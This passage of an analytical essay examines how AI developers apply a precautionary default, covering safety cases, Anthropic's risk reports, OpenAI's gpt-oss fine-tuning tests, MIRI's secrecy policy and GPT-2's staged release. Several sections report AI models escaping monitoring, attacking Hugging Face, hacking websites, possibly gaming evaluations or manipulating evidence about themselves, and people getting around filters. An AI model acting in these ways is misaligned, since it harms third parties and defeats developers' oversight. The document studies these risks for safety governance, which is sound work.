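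OpenAI removed persuasion from its list in April 2025, arguing that the harm did not fit its criteria and that many of the problems called for responses from society. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi found OpenAI's argument unconvincing, since a problem may need a response from both society and the developer. The earlier version had a Critical threshold for a model that could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI still prohibits political manipulation and investigates misuse, but under the 2025 framework a model with that ability would trigger the precautionary default only if it also crossed a threshold in biology, cybersecurity or self-improvement.

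## What evidence lifts the assumption: the burden of proof and safety cases

Under the precautionary default, the developer carries the burden of proof. If convincing evidence of a model's safety never arrives, the model stays restricted.

The standard of proof, meaning how convincing the evidence has to be, is separate from the burden of proof. A developer could accept the whole burden and still meet it easily if the standard were low enough.

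### Drugs, aeroplanes and reactors

Medicine, aviation and nuclear power all put the burden on the company, but they ask for different kinds of proof.

Since 1962, American law has required drug companies to show through well-controlled studies that a new medicine works, as well as showing that it is safe, before the Food and Drug Administration will approve it. An approved drug can still cause harm, and regulators accept side effects in a cancer drug that they would not accept in a headache pill.

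Trials alone can't establish that an airliner is safe, because the acceptable failure rate is too low to observe. American and European regulators want any failure that would destroy the aircraft to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours, and a single plane would need about 114,000 years to fly that long. Manufacturers therefore test parts, analyse how failures could combine, and install backup systems. Feakins and colleagues point out that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions throughout their development, not because they didn't crash in tests.

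Britain formally introduced the safety case for its nuclear industry in 1965. The operator argues in writing that its plant is safe, and the regulator decides whether the argument is good enough. This leaves more room for judgment than fixed rules do, which helps when the technology varies or changes quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) gives a similar reason for asking for strong arguments: the company can't yet specify which tests and safeguards future models will need.

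In all three industries, an outside body can refuse permission. At Anthropic, the chief executive and an employee called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the company's own argument is adequate.

### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case consists of a main claim, smaller claims that support it, evidence, and arguments for why the evidence supports the claims. For example, a developer might cite a model's score of 20% on a virology test as evidence that the model can't help a novice make a weapon. The developer still has to explain why a low score on that test means the model can't help, and the explanation may be wrong even if the score is right. Feakins and colleagues found that one published framework for AI left out this step and placed evidence directly under the claim that a system posed no risk of a novel cyberattack.

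Safety engineers use the term "defeater" for a fact that would invalidate an argument. A good safety case lists its own defeaters so that people know what to watch for.

*Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems* (2024), by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, sorts the arguments developers could make that their AI systems are safe. A developer can argue that the model cannot cause serious harm, that safeguards would prevent the harm, or that the model could cause it but can be trusted not to. The paper adds a fourth argument for a later stage, when people might defer to the judgment of credible AI advisers.

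The simplest safety argument is that a model is unable to cause serious harm. This argument can fail if tests don't reveal the model's full ability, and it stops holding as models improve. Anthropic expects its own safety argument about sabotage to rely heavily on its models' limits at first, and later to need monitoring, code review and evidence about the models' behaviour.

Arguments from safeguards work only if the safeguards hold up against people trying to get around them and, in the case of sabotage, against the model itself. Arguments from trust are the hardest to support because a model may behave well only when it recognises a test. They also offer limited assurance against misuse, since a user can deceive even a well-meaning model by lying about why they want information.

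### A worked example: novices and biological weapons

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) makes a detailed case for something very close to the claim that releasing a model won't meaningfully help a novice build a biological weapon. The company argued that its weaker models are unable to give such help and that safeguards prevent its stronger ones from giving it.

In the planning trial described earlier, people who had Claude Sonnet 4 scored 1.7 times as high as people with only the internet. People who had Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high, still below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, and all of them made critical errors. Even so, Anthropic accepted the inability argument only for Sonnet 4. Experts who had questioned Opus 4 at length thought it substantially increased the risk in parts of the process.

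For Opus 4 and later models, Anthropic assumed that the model might help and argued that its safeguards would prevent that. The whole case looks roughly like this:

| Supporting claim | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| A weaker model gives a novice too little help to matter | Planning trial, expert questioning and tests of knowledge | A better test that draws out more ability, or a novice who succeeds in practice |
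| With a stronger model, a novice would still need help for weeks or months | Anthropic's expectation, given how complex the work is | A novice who gets a workable plan in one sitting |
| Filters block that help, and reliable ways around them are rare | Rewards of up to $45,000 for outsiders who find one, and searches of the dark web | A jailbreak that works on most questions and stays open for weeks |
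| The filters run on every route to the model | Identical test prompts sent regularly to several platforms | A route that nobody put on the list |
| People who are exempt from the filters won't misuse the model | Manual vetting and monitoring for leaked access keys | A dishonest applicant or a stolen key |
| Most attackers can't steal the weights | Security controls | A theft by an ordinary criminal group |

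Some of these claims are more solid than others. Anthropic wrote that it couldn't say confidently whether a single session might be enough to help a novice. If it were, the filters would still block many requests, but the company would be less confident in them. It also limited the claim about theft to "most attackers", excluding sophisticated insiders and state-backed hackers.

Anthropic had expected a highly effective, publicly known jailbreak to be available on no more than one day in every five to ten. It knew of none since May 2025, which was better than expected, but fixing the jailbreaks that its paid testers and other outsiders found took longer than it had hoped. Its searches of private forums turned up nothing, though Anthropic acknowledged that it might have failed to get into the right ones.

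The five claims about stronger models must also all be true, because an attacker needs only one gap. If a developer is 95% sure of each claim and the possible errors are independent, the probability that all five are true is only 77%, so the overall case can be fairly weak even when each claim looks safe. The chance of disaster is lower than the remaining 23%, because a false claim makes misuse possible rather than certain.

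Anthropic rated the remaining risk "very low but not negligible" and judged its case strong enough to meet the standard it recommends to the whole industry.

### A route nobody listed

One of those claims was false when Anthropic published it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), the filters did not run between May 2025 and April 2026 on the platforms Anthropic uses to collect human feedback on its models. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and generated around 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but Anthropic thinks an attacker could probably have got a job with one of the vendors.

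A setting meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging. The absence of alarms therefore told Anthropic nothing.

Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything people had typed during those eleven months. The model flagged 1,197 conversations, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate attempts to test the models. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic now rates the weapons risk its models posed in February as low instead of very low, and it thinks other such gaps are more likely than it had assumed.

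The evidence in the February case could have been accurate and still missed this. Anthropic had regularly sent identical prompts to Amazon's cloud, Google's cloud and its own service to check that the filters worked the same way on each, but it had not considered the feedback platforms as a source of risk. More testing on the listed platforms would not have helped. But because Anthropic had written down its claims, it could identify which one had failed and revise its conclusion. A general assurance that its safeguards were strong would have been much harder to correct.

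### A sound conclusion from a weak argument

The February report also covered sabotage, novel weapons and automated research. Anthropic had piloted its assessment of sabotage risk a few months earlier. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) found a very low but not fully negligible risk from the models of summer 2025. The company published two reviews alongside the report.

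Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was far from able to replace human researchers, relying partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that the argument left out the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before fully automating it.

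METR would probably have rejected the conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence Anthropic presented, but it accepted the conclusion because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model. Given the corrections Anthropic planned to make, METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) no longer objected to how Anthropic presented the evidence, but still found flaws in the overall argument.

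If developers bear the burden of proof, reaching the right conclusion isn't enough, because the same method may lead them to a wrong one next time. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the August report, hints at how that could happen. It agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that these models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

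### What AI safety cases leave out

Feakins and colleagues think most AI safety cases start far too late. Developers train a model, test it, and then argue that it is safe to release because they couldn't find anything wrong with it. In older industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin the design and update it until they retire the system. For a frontier model, this would mean recording decisions about training data and methods, and what happens after release.

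Anthropic's admissions support the criticism. In April 2026, Anthropic reported errors in how it had trained, monitored, evaluated and secured its Mythos Preview model. It didn't think these errors made the model very dangerous, but it said the same rigour would be insufficient for more capable models. A safety case based only on tests of the finished model could easily miss problems like these.

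Feakins and colleagues also find that AI developers lack the agreed lists of hazards and detailed industry standards that carmakers can build on. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) notes that most existing standards for managing AI risk predate frontier models and address narrower systems. It adds that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their models. Some of the problems it identifies need more research, but others are harder to excuse because they arise from organisations not following already agreed practices.

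### Arguing towards the answer

In September 2006, a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan after refuelling in mid-air, and all 14 people on board died. The Nimrod had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry, called it "a lamentable job from start to finish" in his *Nimrod Review* (2009). The people who prepared it treated the work as paperwork because they assumed that an aircraft that had flown for more than thirty years was safe. Haddon-Cave concluded that a careful safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the accident.

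Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that because safety cases require people to show that a system is safe, they encourage people to look for evidence that it is. She would prefer that they look for ways it could be dangerous. The AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt has a related worry about frontier models and, according to Feakins and colleagues, would prefer that developers concentrate on collecting evidence.

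Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already begins with a search for hazards, and that critics are describing "paper safety", a document written only to justify a decision already made. That is a fair defence of the method, but it offers little reassurance when the people writing the safety case work for a company that wants to release the model. The Nimrod's engineers were also supposed to look for hazards, and their safety case still missed serious ones.

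Haddon-Cave proposed renaming safety cases "risk cases" to change how people think about them. Clymer and colleagues went further, suggesting that reviewers consider a risk case, which argues that the system is dangerous, alongside the developer's safety case. Feakins and colleagues object that the British defence ministry has considered and rejected risk cases. Even so, having someone write the opposing case seems worthwhile for a model that might cause a catastrophe, because it gives at least one person a reason to look for a route to catastrophe that nobody listed.

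### How safe is safe enough?

Nobody can prove that a complex system will never cause harm, and safety engineers don't try to. British regulation requires companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable". A company can stop adding precautions only when the next one would require a sacrifice grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds.

This is stricter than the earlier break-even rule, under which a precaution is worth taking if *C* < *peL*. If "grossly disproportionate" means more than three times the benefit, the company has to take the precaution whenever *C* < 3*peL*. A precaution that costs 100 and prevents an expected loss of 50 is not worth taking under the break-even rule, but the company would have to take it under this one because 100 is less than 150.

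Anthropic reasons in a similar way about novel biological weapons. In its February report, it said it had not extended its filters to every use that might contribute to such weapons, because doing so could hold back useful research in the life sciences. It rated the risk as low, "but with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic gave no figures for the research that would be lost or the risk that would be avoided, so it is hard to judge whether the sacrifice would have been grossly disproportionate.

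Feakins and colleagues recommend the British standard partly as a way to handle tiny chances of human extinction. But it doesn't solve the problem of vast losses described earlier, because no sacrifice is disproportionate to an infinite loss. Someone must still decide how large a risk people may impose on others. Britain's safety regulator has done so for industrial hazards. It treats a yearly risk of death of 1 in 10,000 as the most that a member of the public should normally have to tolerate, and a risk of about 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

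Frontier developers have no comparable figures. Anthropic's ratings of "very low" and "low" could mean one in a thousand or one in a million, so readers can't tell how much the estimated risk rose when a rating changed. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company raised its rating for misalignment from very low to low in August after cybersecurity incidents. According to The Next Web, Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low" but chose the higher rating because of its uncertainty. That was the cautious choice, but it means the rating didn't follow from the written case.

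Risk managers normally decide how much risk is acceptable before they measure it, as Ziosi and colleagues describe. Otherwise a company can adjust the standard to fit the result. Until July, Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons covered models that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers. The new threshold covers models that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human experts. In August the company said its models might significantly help such attackers but did not meet the new threshold. There may be good reasons for the narrower wording, but a regulator would be suspicious if a drug company rewrote its safety criterion shortly before its drug would have failed the old one.

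### When the model can affect the evidence

Unlike an aeroplane, a capable model might influence its own inspection, either by behaving differently in tests or because the developer uses models to produce and check the evidence. Anthropic warns in its policy that AI systems may eventually do much of the research behind risk assessments, and that developers would then have to consider whether the systems had manipulated key evidence.

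Anthropic already relies on its models for some of this work. Claude Sonnet 5 searched the contractors' conversations for misuse. Staff read the 62 flagged conversations that remained and a random 30 from the deliberate tests. Neither group included any that Sonnet 5 had passed as harmless, so reading them could reveal false alarms but not misuse the model had missed. A random sample of the unflagged conversations would have been a better check, though even a fairly large one could miss very rare misuse.

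Anthropic also gave a version of its Mythos 5 model access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it review a draft of the August report's misalignment section. The review called one part "more reassuring than the full record supports" and criticised Anthropic for redacting an informative incident. This criticism and Anthropic's decision to publish it are encouraging, but a review that found no problems would have been weak evidence, because the model was assessing a case about itself and closely related models.

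Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) divides the misalignment case into eight claims. The first is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Several later claims depend on it, because good results on other tests would mean much less if a model could reason and act covertly. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, points out that the evidence for this first claim comes largely from evaluations, which a model with strong covert abilities might recognise and manipulate. He still thinks the claim is probably true of current models.

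He is more sceptical that Anthropic would notice bad behaviour. He notes that during one evaluation, its models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three cases, and that Anthropic found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to look back. This is worrying even if the models are not deceptive. The best available answer is evidence that could not all fail for the same reason, such as monitoring by older and weaker models, human reading of random samples, and tests by outsiders.

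### Who checks the case

Independent reviewers can partly answer almost every objection above. They have less reason to want the model released, may think of routes the developer overlooked, and can reject a standard that the developer has changed to suit itself. Anthropic's policy calls for reviewers who know how safety tests can mislead and who have no financial interest in the company. But it requires a full outside review only when a report both covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research and contains significant redactions. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, can request one at other times, but did not for the August report.

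Formal independence doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will do the job well. The Nimrod's safety case had an independent adviser, the defence company QinetiQ, but Haddon-Cave found that QinetiQ had also failed to do its job properly. A reviewer also needs time, access and the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

The reviews of the August report provided these to different degrees. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, based their fairly light review only on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. METR later had much greater access when it studied how much AI is speeding up research at Anthropic. It was free to publish its main conclusions about risk. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment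 of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other AI developers. The public therefore can't check most of the reasons for METR's conclusions.

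## What the assumption changes in research, testing and release

By the time a model is finished, its developer has made many of the decisions that determine how dangerous it is. A developer who follows the precautionary default therefore takes precautions with the training data and at each later stage.

### Choosing the training data

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights of its Kimi models. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed hacking-related material from the training data and from the simulated environments where the model practises tasks, but kept the general programming material. According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026), the company did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

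Moonshot measured the effect of the cuts with its own test of exploiting real software flaws. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that a comparison version trained without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, while the released model solved 81%. The previous model, Kimi K3, had solved 33.3%. The cuts therefore cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement, and Moonshot still released a model far better at exploiting software flaws than the one it replaced.

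Moonshot reported a score of 85.7% for DeepSeek's rival open model. K3.1 Pro therefore scored below the best open model on this test, whereas the uncut version would not have. This fits Moonshot's stated aim, but that aim is a weak limit. It lets a company publish ever more capable models as long as a competitor has already released a better one.

The cuts probably achieved so little for two reasons. First, Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, notes that Moonshot built the model on the same base as K3 and changed mainly the later training, so the cuts probably didn't remove the base model's knowledge. Second, finding a flaw in a program takes much the same skill as fixing one. K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on a test of coding agents, just behind the 66.4% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, so it will probably be useful to hackers too.

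OpenAI had a similar experience with biology. When it trained gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights it planned to publish, it filtered out hazardous biological material and used only about half of several biology datasets. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins et al., 2025) compares the larger gpt-oss model with o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability whose biology data the company had not reduced in this way. After the researchers trained both models to stop refusing requests, the two did about equally well on biology tests. The researchers saw a possible benefit in this, since an attacker might also gain little by training the model on more biology.

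Filtering may still be worthwhile where it takes little effort, but neither company's results suggest that a developer who filters the data can skip the other precautions.

### Securing the laboratory

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, before any release. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said nobody was monitoring the model that escaped because the company had underestimated the model's abilities (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). Axios reports that OpenAI tested the safeguards used on its public products at the time and said it believed they would have prevented the attack.

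OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on the research it considered most dangerous. This saves computing power but fails whenever the developer misjudges a model, which is the mistake a precautionary default should guard against. Under that default, the developer would monitor every sufficiently capable model and stop only after finding good evidence that monitoring was unnecessary.

The rules that OpenAI described in August come much closer to this. The company stopped research runs in which frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed the work piece by piece before letting it resume. It also redesigned its networks so that a single breach would not let a model reach the internet. When staff moved the paused Astra work to more secure systems, they prioritized safety research.

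OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or testing. Detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the small unit of text it produces at each step. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and available reasoning. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. If the model seems to have crossed a critical security boundary, the system pages staff, and OpenAI expects them to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This is a small-scale precautionary default, since staff stop the work without proof that anything is wrong.

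OpenAI estimates that this monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing used to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it. If the monitored work accounts for half of a company's computing, monitoring adds about 10% to the total. OpenAI also said that securing its research had caused "great cost and delays", but gave no figure.

### Training a model to be as dangerous as possible

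Anyone who has a model's weights can train it to stop refusing dangerous requests, so how often the released version refuses them is a poor measure of what an attacker could do with it. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make the larger of the two models as dangerous as they could by training it further, which they call malicious fine-tuning.

They imagined an attacker with technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, who could retrain such a model but not build one from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities.

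For biology, the researchers trained the model to search the web while answering questions from existing datasets. It was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, so they had OpenAI's o3 model insert errors into real protocols and trained gpt-oss to spot them. For cybersecurity, they gave gpt-oss 264 hacking puzzles and a computer terminal, and blocked websites that contained the solutions.

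On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the version retrained on biology beat the experts' estimated score of 20%. The retrained version still did worse than experts at finding errors in protocols.

The hacking training achieved little. Without hints, the model failed every exercise in the simulated networks, usually for general reasons such as mismanaging time limits or abandoning promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws on a private computer could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay unnoticed inside a company's network probably couldn't.

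OpenAI then compared the retrained gpt-oss with o3, which it had already judged to be below its High threshold. The retrained model did worse on nearly all of OpenAI's own tests and about as well on SecureBio's. It was generally better at biology than other models with public weights, but often by a small margin. On SecureBio's tests it scored about three to five points more than a DeepSeek model that could also search the web. OpenAI hadn't retrained the competing models, so the true difference was probably smaller.

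According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that even the retrained version did not reach the High capability level in biology or cybersecurity, and OpenAI published the weights.

This is a much more demanding test than counting refusals, and it lets the developer find a danger before an attacker does. But it could still underestimate the worst case. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their datasets were small, their tools were basic, and they did not try adding the filtered material back. They also measured what an attacker could do in 2025, but the weights will still be available to anyone who later finds a better method. They warned that small risks from successive open releases can add up.

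### Keeping findings private

Some researchers have applied the default to ideas as well as models. In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) made most of its research "nondisclosed-by-default", meaning that results would stay inside the organisation unless somebody explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) called this the most extreme reaction it had seen to worries about openness.

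MIRI was trying to understand how to build AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them. Soares (2018) compared two kinds of discovery this research might produce. Interval arithmetic, a method for tracking rounding errors, makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, and a safety discovery of that kind would be fine to publish. Probability theory, however, helped researchers invent modern machine learning. MIRI could not tell in advance which kind of discovery it would make, so Soares regarded many ideas as "potentially capabilities-relevant until proven harmless".

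Caution was only part of the reason for the policy. Soares also wrote that researchers avoided ideas that might be dangerous to share and reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He expected the policy to speed up the work overall.

He also expected secrecy to have substantial drawbacks, making it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, collaborate with outsiders and raise money. Two years later, MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020) reported limited progress, and MIRI quoted Soares as saying that the new lines of research had "largely failed". The research was highly speculative, so secrecy may not have caused the failure, but it kept outsiders from pointing out what was wrong with the work.

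It is also hard to say what evidence would justify lifting a default of withholding ideas. A developer can test whether a model can break into a computer, but nobody can test a theorem to learn what people will build with it ten years later. Waiting keeps the option of publishing open, as in the earlier forest example, while publishing can't be undone. However, Soares conceded that publishing later gives others less time to build on a result and makes them more likely to waste effort rediscovering it.

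### Limiting access and blocking requests

A developer who keeps the weights private can release a model without giving every user all of its abilities, as OpenAI did with Astra. Most users then get a model whose filters and refusals also block some harmless work. Suppose one request in 10,000 is harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful requests but wrongly blocks 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would stop 95 harmful ones and 9,999 harmless ones. A developer can block fewer harmless requests by filtering only a narrow range of topics, as Anthropic did under ASL-3, or by exempting vetted users. However, exemptions give attackers a reason to impersonate or bribe exempt users.

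### GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could continue a short prompt with several coherent paragraphs. The company had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The largest version had 1.5 billion parameters, or weights, and Kimi K3 has nearly 1,900 times as many.

OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) warned that people might use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, or mass-produce spam, phishing messages and abusive posts. They might also find harmful uses that OpenAI had not thought of. The company therefore published only a much smaller version and withheld the full model's weights, training data and training code. It called the decision an experiment and wrote that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today".

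OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce GPT-2, but it hoped to limit how many would do so at first and to give the field more time to discuss the consequences. In May it adopted a staged release, publishing successively larger versions and studying the effects in between. Researchers at Cornell University asked people how credible they found text from the three larger versions.

| Parameters | Weights released in 2019 | Credibility score out of 10 |
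|---|---|---|
| 124 million | February | No score reported |
| 355 million | May | 6.07 |
| 774 million | August | 6.72 |
| 1.5 billion | November | 6.91 |

Some of the research supported OpenAI's fears. OpenAI reported in August that, in an earlier Cornell study, 72% of one group of readers found selected GPT-2 articles credible, compared with 83% for real New York Times articles. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism. OpenAI also built a detector that recognised about 95% of the largest model's text. The company considered the detector too unreliable to use alone and thought a working system would probably need at least 99.9% accuracy.

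Actual misuse was much harder to find. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) describes how OpenAI monitored websites and forums where people had organised disinformation and hate campaigns. It saw some discussion of misusing GPT-2, mostly by people with little technical understanding, and a few explicit plans. The discussion had died down by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues attributed the discussion to media attention after the announcement, so OpenAI's public warning may have given some people the idea. They also cautioned that they could not easily observe skilled groups such as state-backed hackers.

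Withholding GPT-2 became less useful as others replicated it. By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had done so. A student at the Technical University of Munich planned to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. A group at Brown University published a similar model, partly to show that it was possible.

By November other developers had released larger language models. OpenAI still finished its planned stages, to give the field a complete example of a staged release. OpenAI was also more willing to publish the largest version because people found its text only slightly more credible than the previous version's and the company had seen no strong evidence of misuse.

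### Was the worry misplaced?

People disagreed from the start about OpenAI's decision to withhold the full GPT-2 model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) made a case for releasing it, although its author did not claim to know whether OpenAI should have done so. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake media was easier to produce than ever and that people relied more than ever on social media for the truth.

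Seven years later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in *Our principles* (2026) that the company's nervousness about GPT-2's weights was, in retrospect, "a misplaced worry". But he added that the worry had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he considers one of the most important things the company has worked out.

Altman is probably right that GPT-2 was not very dangerous, but the evidence from 2019 was weaker than it looks. For most of those nine months the public had only the smaller versions, so the lack of misuse was mainly evidence about those versions. OpenAI was also monitoring the people least able to cause serious harm.

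A precaution can be sensible even if the worry behind it turns out to be misplaced. In February 2019 OpenAI didn't know how people would use convincing text that was easy to generate, and its precaution with GPT-2 was fairly mild. Most people who wanted to experiment could use a smaller version, and researchers at four institutions could study the larger ones. MIT Technology Review reports that by November people had already found good uses for GPT-2, such as completing code and correcting grammar.

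The false alarm may still have done harm, because people who remember it could take the next warning less seriously. A developer can limit that harm by saying, as OpenAI did, that it is unsure and is not predicting disaster.

### Holding back or learning from use

After the GPT-2 case, there were two views of what a cautious developer should do. One is to hold a model back until there is good evidence that it is safe. The other, which Altman holds, is to release systems early and often, while their abilities are still modest. He argues that society has to live with each level of AI capability to understand it, and that this "cannot be done in a vacuum".

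OpenAI's staged release of GPT-2 falls somewhere between the two. OpenAI had already built the largest model but withheld it while people used the smaller ones. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) describes this as gaining time to test for bias, prepare for misuse and let society adapt. It also suggests that a neutral board could decide who gets early access, because testers might otherwise hesitate to publish unflattering results for fear of losing their access.

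Iterative deployment relies more heavily on the public. The developer releases each generation of its models and uses what it learns from their use to improve the next. The main argument is that millions of users will do things no tester would think of. Gradual release also gives schools, companies and governments experience with weaker systems before they encounter very capable ones.

The obvious objection to iterative deployment is that developers learn a model is dangerous when it harms people who never agreed to take part in the experiment. The approach also suits a company that earns money from each release. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* observes that Altman's principles also serve to justify OpenAI's business decisions. But Altman presents iterative deployment as only one part of the company's approach to safety.

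Which view is right depends on the kind of harm. Learning from use works well when the harm is small, people notice it quickly and the developer can reverse it. If a chatbot starts giving bad advice about tax returns, users will complain, the developer can correct the model, and most users can amend their returns.

Suppose a flaw in a model on the developer's own servers causes 1 unit of harm a day. If the developer notices the flaw after 30 days and needs 2 more to fix it, the total harm is 32 units. If nobody notices for 300 days, the total is 302, even though the fix still takes 2 days. If the developer had published the weights, people could keep using the flawed copies after day 32, and the harm could reach 365 units in the first year.

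The sum does not help when a single incident could be catastrophic. Somebody using a model to prepare a biological weapon would hide the work, and the first visible sign might be an outbreak. A model that sabotaged its developer's research might leave no obvious trace. In such cases the developer has to get the evidence before release, from tests or closely supervised use by a small group.

OpenAI learned a great deal from the attack on Hugging Face and changed its research practices within weeks. It could act on the lesson because the attack was visible and the damage was limited. But another company was the victim, and OpenAI could have learned some of the same things with less harm if it had been monitoring the model.

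### When the weights are public

Learning from use is least reliable when a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer can't apply what it learns to copies that people have already downloaded. As AsiaOne explains, the developer is also less able to monitor how people use the model, so it may not learn about problems at all.

A developer can reduce this problem by first offering a model through its own servers and publishing the weights later. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, a 2023 paper on release methods, describes how Stability AI tried this with its image generator Stable Diffusion in 2022. The weights leaked 12 days after the hosted release. The paper therefore stresses preventing leaks between release stages, and notes that substantial research into a system's effects on society generally takes weeks, months or years.

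Moonshot deliberately left a similarly short interval: it made K3.1 Pro available through its own service on 23 October and planned to publish the weights by 4 November, 12 days later. That is long enough to find obvious faults, but probably too short to find out how criminals would use the model.

OpenAI published weights at every stage of the GPT-2 release, but it started with the weakest version, so each irreversible step was fairly small. In May, for example, it judged that many others could already train a model as capable as the one it was about to publish. This approach works if danger increases gradually between releases. But the score of Moonshot's models for exploiting software flaws jumped from 33.3% to 81% in a single upgrade, so experience with K3 would have been a poor guide to what people could do with K3.1 Pro.

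Withholding weights also has drawbacks. Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations to inspect and secure their own software, including old systems that get little attention. A hospital that can't send confidential code to an outside company might benefit from a model it can run itself. If the developer has trained the model to be as dangerous as possible and found that it adds little to what attackers can already do, these benefits may well justify publishing the weights.

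That condition will become harder to meet. Wallace and colleagues expect even small open models could eventually reach OpenAI's High threshold if capabilities keep growing at a similar pace. They think developers would then need new ways to keep publishing weights safely, such as preventing users from retraining a model for harmful tasks, and that society would need stronger defences against biological and cyber threats.

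## How laboratories have written caution into charters and safety policies

A developer that handles one model carefully can treat the next one differently unless it has committed to the same precautions. Several laboratories have therefore written their precautions into charters and safety policies. How strongly these documents bind a company depends on what triggers the precautions, what the company has promised to do, who decides, and how easily it can change the promise.

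### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In 2018 OpenAI published a Charter describing how it would pursue its mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. The company worried that the last stage of AGI development might become a race with no time for adequate safety precautions. It therefore promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it.

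This precaution is unusual because it responds to a rival's progress rather than to what a model can do. It would require OpenAI to stop competing just when winning was most valuable. OpenAI left the details to case-by-case agreements, but suggested that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

That trigger depends on several judgments that OpenAI makes itself, and OpenAI has a strong interest in the answers. Suppose it thinks a rival has a 60% chance of building AGI within two years. It would also have to agree that the rival shares its values, takes safety seriously and will get there first. If OpenAI gives itself a 65% chance over the same period, it can say that the rival isn't ahead. It could also dispute whether the rival's system would count as AGI, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most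 economically valuable work.

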